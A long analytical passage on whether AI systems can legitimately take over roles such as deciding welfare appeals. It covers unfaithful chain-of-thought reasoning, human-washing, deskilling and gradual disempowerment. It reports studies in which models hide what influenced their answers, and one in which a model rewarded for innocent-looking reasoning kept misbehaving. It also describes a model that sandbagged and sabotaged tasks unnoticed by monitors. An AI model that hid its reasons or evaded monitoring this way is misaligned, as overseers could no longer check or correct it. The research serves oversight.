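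At the same time, the office could pay welfare lawyers to attack the system. They would submit the same appeal several times, changing the order of the arguments and the quality of the writing, and adding a misleading letter from a skilled advocate. Officers should face the same attacks, since otherwise the comparison would have the same main gap as the persuadability study.

If the system did well, the office could move to a small randomised trial. It might take 2,000 appeals that depend only on records, assign half to the system and half to officers, and contact all the claimants a year later, including those who never complained. An independent reviewer would reopen a sample of files from each group. These checks would be the office's closest equivalent to counting interval cancers. The office should publish beforehand how many serious errors would lead it to stop the trial, and repeat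 the earlier tests whenever the vendor changed the model.

Good results from such a programme would be strong evidence that the system can decide that kind of appeal, but would provide little evidence about appeals that depend on judgement. The randomised trial would also give the system real power over 1,000 people, so the office would need a legislature's permission to start it before anyone knew whether the system was good enough.

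## Does a confident explanation show how the decision was made?

Appeals that depend on judgement are the hardest to test, so the office may have to rely more on the system's written reasons to check them. Suppose a claimant says she left her job because her manager bullied her. The system rejects her account, and its ruling says that the dates in her letter don't match her employer's records. A caseworker who spoke to her on the phone had also written "Didn't believe a word of it" in her file, but the ruling doesn't mention that note.

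The ruling is persuasive if it convinces readers that the decision was right. It is correct if the dates really conflict and the law treats that as a reason to reject her account. It is faithful if the conflicting dates, and not the note, led the system to reject her account. A ruling can be persuasive and correct without being faithful. An officer who openly applies last year's earnings limit writes a ruling that is faithful but incorrect.

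*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they produced the answer. It needn't list every calculation, but changing a stated step should be able to change the conclusion. In one of the paper's examples, a model added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying digits from column to column. The sum was right and the method was a good one, but the description left out part of what the model had done.

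### Planting a hint

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's answer, so they plant a cause themselves and see whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this as follows:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
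3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning that the model wrote before answering acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of those switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The best-known study of this kind is Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). According to Young, when hints influenced the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so detail was not evidence that an explanation was honest. When further training made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

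Young tested 12 models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not have noticeably higher rates.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study, 59% in another that Barez and colleagues cite, and 74.8% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and he used a broader definition of acknowledgement. His two marking methods also gave different results. For the professor hint, an AI judge put the rate at 53.9%, while a method that first searched for words such as "professor" put it at 97.3%. A model can mention the professor without acknowledging that it relied on the hint. Quoting any one of these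 figures as the rate at which AI explanations are faithful would therefore be a mistake.

The differences between hints are more useful to the benefits office, because some of the hints resemble things that an appeal file might contain.

| What the hint claimed | How often models acknowledged it | A similar influence on an appeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% | The system's own earlier decision to stop the payments |
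| An expert believed this answer | 53.9% | The caseworker's note |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 69.9% | A database field showing the expected result |
| The automatic marking scheme expected this answer | 77.7% | A target for the number of refusals |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | A ruling that the system was not supposed to see |

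The parallels are loose, but the two influences that models acknowledged least often are also the most ordinary, since every appeal follows an earlier decision and officials routinely write down their opinions.

Claimants would also see less than Young's judge did. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For one of OpenAI's models, it appeared in 93% of the reasoning and none of the answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but it might simply be that short answers to multiple-choice questions leave most things out. Either way, a claimant receives the ruling without the reasoning behind it. If caseworkers' notes changed 200 rulings a year and the system's answers mentioned them at the same 28.6% rate, about 57 claimants would learn that a note had counted against them, and the other 143 would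 contest their rulings on other grounds.

Changing the answer doesn't always change the reasoning much either. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared 71 pairs of responses in which a model had switched its answer. The reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs where the answer stayed the same, though GPT-4o's reasoning did change with its answers. The similarity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two opposite rulings on the same file would repeat many of the same facts.

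A harder test is to plant the influence in the model's own reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a thought telling the model to leave Einstein out of its answer, sometimes for a plausible reason and sometimes because it hated humans. The inserted thoughts affected the answers, but the models did not say so.

Many researchers still treat a model's written reasoning as an account of how the model works. Barez and colleagues used an AI model to classify 1,000 recent papers about such reasoning, and found that 217 relied on it as an account of this kind for their methods or safety arguments. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did.

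### Leaving out a reason

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model performs many calculations at once, so any explanation short enough to read has to leave some out.

The researchers took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced all of it with three dots. This changed the model's answer more than a fifth of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. The reasoning had therefore helped produce the answer even though it didn't mention the hint. The researchers also had models answer the same question many times. With the professor hint, one small model had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts, although the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference with two less conspicuous hints.

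This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the written reasoning is only for show, but it doesn't help the claimant much. She gets only one ruling. If each attempt had the same independent chance of mentioning the professor, a 13% chance per attempt would give a 90% chance that at least one of 16 attempts did. Her ruling may be merely incomplete, but it leaves out the caseworker's note, which she would have answered if she had known about it.

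### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

Even an incomplete explanation can help an inspector notice that something is wrong. AI companies therefore measure monitorability, which is how well someone can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model on 3 September, says that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without the monitors noticing. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card calls this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

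These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, an instruction no one would give a benefits system. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and saw no evidence that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text. But OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

The trend may continue. Astra uses looped transformers, which let a model do more of its processing before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

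### What makes people believe an AI system

A reviewer who can't run these tests may ask whether the ruling is convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

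The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than the non-political chat did, and the AI systems moved the ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p, and an AI system by about 21p.

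Confident wording doesn't seem to explain the AI systems' success. They used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, but also fewer hedges, and allowing for these differences didn't reduce their advantage. The number of claims seems to matter more. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited one to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching.

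Claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones. People were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline does little to protect a claimant, because a reviewer has to be convinced only once, when she signs the ruling. She does have advantages that these people lacked, including legal training and the file. But if a ruling made 37 claims and she had 20 minutes to review it, she would have about 32 seconds to check each one.

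### When persuasiveness stops being evidence

Volokh would use persuasiveness to test whether a system is fit to judge. The test works only if the system is much less persuasive when it is wrong.

Suppose a panel reads 100 rulings, half of them right and half wrong. If a plain writer wrote them, the panel accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, or 40 right rulings and 10 wrong ones. A ruling it accepts therefore has an 80% chance of being right. If a brilliant writer wrote them, the panel accepts 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones, or about 48 right rulings and 45 wrong ones. A ruling it accepts now has only a 51% chance of being right. Yet the brilliant writer convinces the panel more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain writer, and would easily beat the plain writer on Volokh's test.

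In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (Re, 2024), the law professor Richard Re predicts that readers may eventually realise AI can write a good opinion for almost any result in a contested case. If they do, they may stop reading opinions and look instead at who made the decision and what its consequences will be.

Re also describes a more hopeful possibility: each side has the best available argument, and the stronger case becomes obvious. He imagines a rule requiring an AI tool to write a dissent from every judicial opinion. Like showing a panel rival opinions side by side, this would work only if the right side were easier to argue for. Re worries that AI could instead make easy cases look evenly balanced.

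The office could test whether comparing rulings is useful by using appeals whose answers it already knows. The system would write a ruling for each side, and the panel would pick one without seeing the answer. The comparison would be useful if the panel chose correctly 90% of the time, but if it was right only about half the time, it would be doing no better than guessing.

### People also find their reasons afterwards

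A defender of the system can reply that officers and judges don't reliably report what caused their decisions either. In the war crimes experiment, federal judges wrote about a precedent that had no detectable effect on how they ruled. Re points out that clerks ghostwrite the vast majority of US judicial opinions, and calls the results "ratified rationalizations", meaning justifications that someone else writes and the judge endorses. Similarly, the English judge Colin Birss asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law he already understood, and put its paragraph in his judgment.

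The opinions still have value, because lawyers assess an opinion as a justification of the result, not as a report of how the judge reached it. On this view, it would be unfair to reject the benefits system because its explanations don't show how it made its decisions, since officers have never had to meet that standard.

This is a good reply when a reviewer can check the reasons against the record and those reasons allow only one lawful result. If a benefit requires two years of contributions and the claimant has paid for only one, the caseworker's note can't have changed the outcome, because an officer who had never seen it would also have had to reject her claim.

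The reply doesn't work when the law allows more than one result. The bullied claimant may have got her dates wrong because she was lying, or because she was upset and writing six months later. A reasonable officer could have believed her. The reviewer can confirm that the dates conflict, but she can't tell from that whether the system would have overlooked the conflict without the note. Most long files contain something that could justify a refusal, so a biased decision-maker can usually find a respectable reason. Re warns that AI tools could help a biased judge hide the real reason.

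The difficulty of writing an opinion has also acted as a check on judges, who sometimes find that an opinion "will not write" and change their decision because they can't justify it. A human judge's opinion is therefore some evidence that a person looked for a justification and found one. Re expects judges to change their decisions for this reason less often as AI makes it easier to produce a plausible opinion for a weak position. An opinion from a system that could have justified either result is weaker evidence, although judges with very good clerks have always had some of the same ability to justify either result.

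### Changing one fact and running the appeal again

The most direct way to find out what influenced a decision is to change one thing and see whether the decision changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to mistakes that models made in ordinary use. For example, in 26 out of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma model misdescribed the numbers that a short program could produce. The program labelled two inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the labels had been misleading it.

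The office could make two copies of the claimant's file, remove the caseworker's note from one, and run each copy 30 times, since the system may not always give the same answer. If it rejected her 27 times with the note and 9 times without it, the note had a large effect, and a ruling that didn't mention it left out an important factor. The office should also correct the dates and leave the note in place. If the system still rejected her just as often, the dates, which its ruling gave as the reason, would have had little or no influence on the result.

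These tests cover only the factors that somebody thinks of changing. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI system suggest the changes and run the experiments, for about $1–2 per investigation. At that price, the office could investigate all 10,000 appeals for $10,000–20,000 a year, though appeal files might well be longer and cost more. Reading the model's internal activity is not yet a good substitute. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools for this, and none helped another AI system predict which changes would matter.

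As Volokh pointed out, nobody can reliably rerun a case with a human judge, and the same is true of an officer. The office could give the file to two groups of officers, one with the note and one without, but it would learn only whether such notes influence officers in general, not whether this note influenced the officer who rejected the claimant.

The office should run these tests on a few hundred appeals that call for judgement before it relies on the system's reasons. If changing the stated reasons usually changed the result, and changing anything else rarely did, that would be good evidence that the system decided for the reasons it gave. If unstated factors often changed the result, reviewers would have to rerun individual appeals instead of trusting the rulings.

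It should also avoid training the system to write reasons that its reviewers like. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked innocent to a monitor. The model learned to write such reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

Some hidden influences are easy to remove once the office finds them, such as caseworkers' opinions, which it can delete from the file before the system reads it. The office can't remove the claimant's writing style in the same way, because it is part of the letter that contains her evidence.

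## Does public acceptance make an AI role-holder legitimate?

Most claimants will never hear about such tests, and will judge the system by how it seems to treat them. Suppose that after a year the office surveys all 10,000 claimants, and 80% say the system treated them fairly. The system would then have descriptive legitimacy. Whether it needs anything more depends partly on why people accept a decision-maker, which psychologists were studying in human courts long before anyone tested reactions to AI judges.

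### Tyler's findings on procedural justice

The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people obey the law partly because they think the authorities use fair procedures, not only because the results suit them. This idea, called procedural justice, underlies most studies of how people react to AI judges.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) explains the two findings that matter most here. People think a procedure is fairer if they can tell their side of the story. This is partly because speaking might change the result, but people value the chance even when it has little influence, because an authority that listens is treating them as members of the community. They have to feel heard, so a hearing that looks like a sham won't have this effect. People also accept decisions more readily if they get reasons that seem sincere and specific, and those who ask for reasons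 are usually the ones who lost.

An official could use these findings to treat claimants better, or to make a bad decision easier to swallow.

### The robot court experiments

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested whether the findings also hold for machines. Each participant, drawn from a sample that matched the US population, read one story in which a man named John Smith was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether Smith could speak at a hearing, and whether anyone could retrace the decision using a flowchart. They described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second, larger experiment used only the bail story.

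| Change to the procedure | First experiment (1,710 people) | Second experiment (5,086 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An algorithm decides instead of a person | −0.466 points | −0.578 points |
| John gets a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| People can retrace the decision | +0.305 | +0.295 |

Participants rated human judges about half a point higher than the algorithm. The gap was not clearly larger for a prison sentence than for a camera, although sentencing has much higher stakes and calls for moral judgement. More surprisingly, a hearing raised the algorithm's rating about as much as the human judge's, so participants didn't seem to regard talking to a machine as pointless.

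In the second experiment, a hearing and a traceable decision together raised scores by about 0.58 points, almost exactly the gap between human judges and algorithms. An algorithm with both therefore scored about as well as a human judge with neither, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". The comparison is rather generous to the algorithm, because human judges can also hold hearings and explain their decisions, and those who did kept their lead. But the benefits office might be able to afford a long hearing for everyone if the system conducts it, though not if an officer does.

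The researchers also tried to explain the gap. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for about 29% of it and doubts about its thoroughness for 27%. The belief that it didn't understand John's perspective accounted for 12%, and the belief that he had less chance to voice his arguments for only 2%. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that the researchers couldn't check. If the estimates are roughly right, the public's main worry is closer to Volokh's question of whether the machine does the job well than to Susienka's demand for someone who grasps the stakes. In that case, good test results might reduce the worry.

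### Reasons and human reviewers

For *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024), Henning and Langenbach gave 4,250 people in Germany three stories about public decisions: an asylum seeker wanted to move nearer to his sister, a mother wanted a nursery place, and a graduate applied for a master's course. Some participants saw only the result, some also saw a general rule, and others learned how the rule applied to the person or what would have changed the result. Individual reasons made decisions seem fairer than general rules did. They raised the perceived fairness of machines' decisions more than that of officials' decisions, and in some cases effectively closed the gap between the two.

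The researchers wrote these reasons themselves, in a stylised form that would suit either an official or a machine. Participants could not tell whether the reasons had produced the decision. They would presumably have been just as pleased with a ruling that concealed the influence of a caseworker's note as with one that gave the actual reasons for the decision.

A human reviewer has a similar effect. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Some read about a human judge, some about an algorithm, and some about a person who saw the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Adding the person eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between the judge and the algorithm, even when the person barely looked at the case, though among Black liberals it only narrowed the gap.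 In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) likewise found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human ones, but rated joint human and AI decisions much like human decisions.

The 2026 court study warns of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate. This could easily happen at the benefits office. Careless reviewers could raise the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 685, as in the earlier example, while claimants who reacted like the study's participants would think the office had become fairer. *Putting a human in the loop*, by Sele and Chugunova, also found, in a small experiment with 292 people, that involving a human in a prediction task made people more willing to use automated recommendations but made the resulting predictions less accurate.

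### Where the studies conflict

In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment about redistributing money, more than 60% of participants chose an algorithm over a person as the decision-maker. Yet they rated people's decisions more favourably than the algorithm's. A government could therefore reach opposite conclusions about what the public accepts, depending on whether it asked who should decide or whether a particular decision was fair.

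A study of China conflicts more directly with the court experiments. *Power in the Loop*, a conference paper from August 2026, examined the Health Code, which combined an algorithm with officials' discretion to decide who had to quarantine during the COVID-19 pandemic. Asked about cases in which they were confident that they posed no risk, respondents were less likely to call a quarantine decision reasonable if officials had taken part than if the system had made it alone, even after the researchers controlled for trust in government. Ethnic minorities, women and people registered as rural residents were especially likely to see full automation as more legitimate, while Communist Party members leaned the other way.

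The paper suggests that disadvantaged groups expected officials to discriminate against them, while party members expected to benefit from officials' discretion. This seems plausible, and it would explain why the same safeguard raises acceptance in one place and lowers it in another. But the studies also asked different questions. The Chinese respondents were judging a decision about themselves that they believed was wrong, and an official's involvement may have given them someone to blame.

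It is therefore risky to generalize a finding about public acceptance from one country to another, or even from one group of claimants to another. If most claimants trust the office's reviewers but a minority has good reason to fear them, an 80% approval rate could hide the views of the people the office treats worst.

### Abiri's case for seeking acceptance

Abiri thinks regulators should make public recognition of AI systems' authority an explicit aim, separate from making the systems safe and accurate. He points to social media companies, which gave far more people a chance to be heard and still faced a crisis over who had given them the right to set the rules. He argues that governments that look only at performance put protest down to ignorance and respond with better publicity. People may be protesting because the system lacks authorisation, its decisions aren't explained, or there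 is no way to challenge them.

His principle of integration is that the rules for an AI system should come from bodies that people already recognise as entitled to make rules. In the benefits office, that means a legislature or an agency with public procedures rather than the vendor. The principle of familiarity requires rules that people can learn and use, such as a short rulebook in plain language, kept in one place, with advance notice of important changes. Under the principle of contestation, anyone with a serious complaint gets a prompt review by someone impartial who can correct the decision, and the office publishes what it has changed because of appeals.

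These principles are sensible, but they are easier to defend as ways of giving claimants what they are owed than as ways of winning their approval. If approval were the goal, the office should prefer a friendly voice and a token reviewer whenever they won as much approval for less money. Abiri clearly doesn't want that, since he warns against "legitimacy-washing" and against appeals that never change anything. He also says such procedures lose their effect when people think they are just for show.

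People often don't see empty procedures as theatre. In the 2026 court study, a token review worked as well as a careful one. Abiri himself cites research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that following legal forms made policies, including online censorship, seem more legitimate even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. So the objection to empty procedures can't be only that they fail to persuade.

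### How the public can be wrong

Stone and Mittelstadt make a simpler objection, that such procedures can make power look legitimate without meeting the conditions for legitimacy. We need to know those conditions before we can tell whether the public has judged correctly.

People may be especially likely to misjudge automated systems, because software can look objective when it isn't and companies often keep it secret. As an institution becomes part of daily life, people reconsider its right to be there less often and overlook its misconduct more readily.

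This complicates Volokh's hope that hostility to AI judges would fade as hostility to in vitro fertilisation did. Opposition can fade because people learn that a technology is harmless or because they stop noticing the harm. With fertility treatment, people could see healthy children. A claimant whom the benefits system wrongly refuses may never learn of the mistake, so she is much less likely to correct a false belief about the system.

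Stone and Mittelstadt accept public opinion as a rough guide to legitimacy. They note that organisations that depend on public support can be made to change, as campaigners against sweatshop labour showed with Nike and Apple.

### Evidence, condition or neither

Acceptance is evidence of legitimacy only if people would withhold it from an illegitimate system. If 80% of claimants would approve of the office whether its reviewers spent 20 minutes or 20 seconds on each ruling, their approval is no evidence of how long the reviewers spend.

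Public acceptance may be equally uninformative about whether anyone had the right to appoint the system. In the bail story, participants read only that the state used an algorithm for these decisions, so their answers can't show whether they cared who had authorised it. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes a related experiment that Engel ran with colleagues. Participants did a tedious task for money, paid a 30% tax that went to organisations on a list, and could pay extra for a say in which ones received it. The more influence a voting rule gave them, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid the tax. But most expected the others to choose recipients they also liked, and the researchers concluded that participants wanted influence mainly to get the result they preferred. If claimants are similar, many who win will be content with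 a system that nobody had the right to install.

Governments can also produce acceptance directly. Engel calls managing perceptions a classic task of government and notes that AI could help by tailoring messages to each person. But if people approve of an AI system because a chatbot persuaded them to, their approval is poor evidence that the system is legitimate.

Widespread rejection is probably better evidence about a system's legitimacy than widespread approval, because people who have used the system may know about faults that its managers have missed. Australians were loudly criticising Robodebt almost three years before the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. But people can reject a good system too, so their complaints are a reason to investigate it but don't prove that it is at fault.

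Acceptance might instead be a condition of legitimacy, so that a system nobody accepted would have no right to decide even if it met every other requirement. In practice, a system does need some acceptance. If all 10,000 claimants refused to accept its rulings and demanded an officer, the office would have to rehire its staff. But a moral requirement of acceptance would let people veto a role-holder out of prejudice. Many people once refused to accept women as judges, and their refusal did not make those judges illegitimate. Defenders of the requirement could count only reasonable objections, but they would then need a standard of reasonableness, and legitimacy would depend on that standard rather than on how many people accepted the system.

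Acceptance still has some value in itself. A claimant who leaves a hearing feeling that nobody listened has lost something, even if the ruling was right. That is a reason for the office to listen to her properly when it uses its power, but it doesn't settle whether the office should have that power.

Acceptance isn't a form of consent, because it is an attitude a person may have without anyone asking her, whereas consent is something she gives. A driver may think speed cameras are fair without having agreed to them, and a builder may agree to an AI arbitrator he distrusts because it is cheap. Even if 8,000 claimants approve of an AI system, the other 2,000 haven't thereby agreed to it.

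### Findings that would make acceptance worth more

It would help to know whether people still accept an AI system after it decides against them. In every version of the robot court stories, the person who lost was John Smith, not a participant. *Ruled by robots* found that people's ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and their ideas of fairness, which suggests that approval could fall sharply among people who lose out.

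The office could find out during its randomised trial by asking all 2,000 claimants about fairness before the ruling, a month after it and a year after it. Suppose 80% of claimants in both groups approve before the ruling, but a month later only 40% of those who lost when the system decided still approve, compared with 70% of those who lost when an officer decided. Much of the early approval of the system would then have come from hope of winning. If the two groups of losing claimants gave similar answers even after a year, the office would have much better evidence that people can accept the system's decisions.

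Researchers could also test whether acceptance depends on real safeguards or only on their appearance. They could describe two offices that both have human reviewers. In one, the reviewers read the whole file and catch 40% of the system's mistakes, while in the other they spend 20 seconds on each ruling and catch 2%. Some participants would see these figures, and others would learn only that a person checks every ruling. If the figures made no difference to the ratings, public approval would be almost useless as a guide to whether the safeguards work. If people who saw the figures rated the second office much lower, approval could be a useful check on offices that publish them, though the second office would then have a strong reason to keep its figures secret.

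## Can a role be taken back after it is handed over?

Suppose claimants turn against the benefits system in its fifth year, and the legislature considers bringing the officers back. A vote would end the system's authority at once, but it wouldn't supply people to decide appeals, because the 20 officers have left and only the two reviewers remain.

The office receives about 833 appeals a month. If the reviewers went back to hearing appeals in full, they could decide about 83 a month between them, so the backlog would grow by 750 a month. If recruiting and training 20 officers took nine months, 6,750 people would be waiting when the new officers started, and the office would need another 14 officers to clear the queue within a year. Legislators who saw these figures might well leave the system running.

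### What a withdrawal needs

People usually give authority or consent on the understanding that they can take it back. A patient can't withdraw consent to an operation that is over, but that exception doesn't apply to a power that someone uses year after year. In McFadzean's experiment, revoking an authorisation stopped a program from taking over. This was an easy case because no claimants were waiting for the program's work.

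To take the role back, the office would need people who can still decide appeals, and records they can learn from. If the system has spent five years working out which reasons for leaving a job count as "good cause", new officers will need to study its past rulings. If those rulings concealed the system's real reasons, the officers would learn the wrong lessons from them.

An office that can only replace one AI system with another hasn't kept the power to return the role to people. A second supplier might still be the quickest remedy for a bad system, because the office could drop it without hiring anyone.

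Taking a role back also requires someone with the power to do it and a reason to act. The manager wants to keep her savings, and the vendor wants to keep its contract. Claimants have the strongest reason to act but no power, and the legislature may not care until many voters do. Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, continued through almost three years of public criticism, even though ending it didn't require the government to rebuild a profession.

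### Mateescu's fifth condition

Mateescu's fifth condition for legitimate delegation is that people keep the practical ability to supervise the work, understand it and judge it for themselves. He is concerned that people who delegate constantly stop doing the things that taught them to judge the work, though he doesn't object to handing over single tasks. He suggests checking whether an arrangement includes periodic reviews and steps that a person must actively confirm.

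An opinion article in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, imagines a benefits caseworker who has accepted an AI system's recommendations for so long that she no longer notices when a case calls for an exception. She approves refusing benefits to someone who missed a deadline because of a hospital stay. Requiring a person to confirm the system's recommendations seems too weak a safeguard in this case. The article recommends moving staff between roles so that they keep using their judgement.

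The office could go further by keeping four officers to decide 2,000 randomly chosen appeals a year without the system's help. This would preserve the skill of deciding appeals, but the officers would make 60 more mistakes a year than the system would on the same appeals.

It could avoid much of this cost by running the system on the same appeals afterwards and sending disagreements to a second officer, who would receive about 244 appeals a year if the errors were independent.

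### Endoscopists before and after AI

Mateescu supports his concern with a survey of 666 people, in which frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking. A survey can't show whether the tools caused this. Better evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI assistance. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

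Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648. With AI they found one in 25.3%, so introducing it didn't clearly improve detection. The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the tool and were less focused without it.

The decline may have other explanations, because nobody randomly assigned the doctors to work with or without AI. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, partly because Poland had suspended a screening programme and they could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the decline. The centres with the best initial results also declined most, as we would expect if some of those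 results had been lucky. Detection of the more dangerous, advanced adenomas hardly changed.

A newer trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

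| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically clear change was that the less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, since the Polish doctors who did worse without AI were still using it for other patients at the time.

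The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The results for the experienced Norwegian doctors are compatible with a change between a fall of about five percentage points and a rise of about two, so these doctors could have had a loss nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. Also, three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

There is little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a separate study by Okumura and colleagues reassuring. In that study, detection without AI did not decline over three years, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over that long a period anyway.

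These findings are of limited use for understanding succession, because all the doctors kept performing colonoscopies. An officer replaced by a system gets no practice, and the office stops training new officers. If 10% of the remaining former officers became unavailable each year, about seven of the original 20 would be left after ten years, and none of them would have decided an appeal in that time.

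### A bank that reversed its cuts

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were actually increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and getting team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs weren't redundant and let the workers keep them.

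The bank could reverse its decision easily because only a few weeks had passed and the workers still knew how to do the job. They also had a union with a reason to challenge the bank's figures and a tribunal that could hear the challenge. The benefits office would have no such union after five years, because its members would have gone. Answering customers' calls gives a worker little power over anyone, so the bank's case is better evidence about keeping the ability to do the work than about authority.

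### When many roles go

A government that could take back one role might be unable to take back a hundred. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions serve people partly because of formal controls, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because they need people to work for them and cooperate.
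2. As AI replaces human work and thought, institutions need people less.
3. The formal controls weaken too, because people have less bargaining power with which to defend them.
4. Losses in one area make losses in others more likely. For example, companies that no longer need workers may use their wealth to influence politics.
5. Many small replacements could therefore leave people with little say over the institutions that govern them.

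For example, a government that wanted to ignore an election result would need police to control protests and officials to carry out its orders, and either group might refuse. The benefits officers have a little of this power, since they can strike or refuse to apply an unlawful rule. Replacing 20 of them with AI would hardly affect the balance of power between the government and its citizens, but replacing most officials, police and soldiers might.

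According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the argument includes a similar point about culture. Until now, a culture could survive only if it kept its people productive enough. If AI did the work, a culture could become much worse for people without collapsing.

### Can legitimate steps lead to an illegitimate result?

Suppose that 100 offices like this one hand over their appeals, one after another, and the state can train 200 officers a year, enough to restaff ten offices. Before each vote, the minister tells the legislature that the office in question could return to human officers within about a year. This is true of each office on its own, but restaffing all 100 would take ten years.

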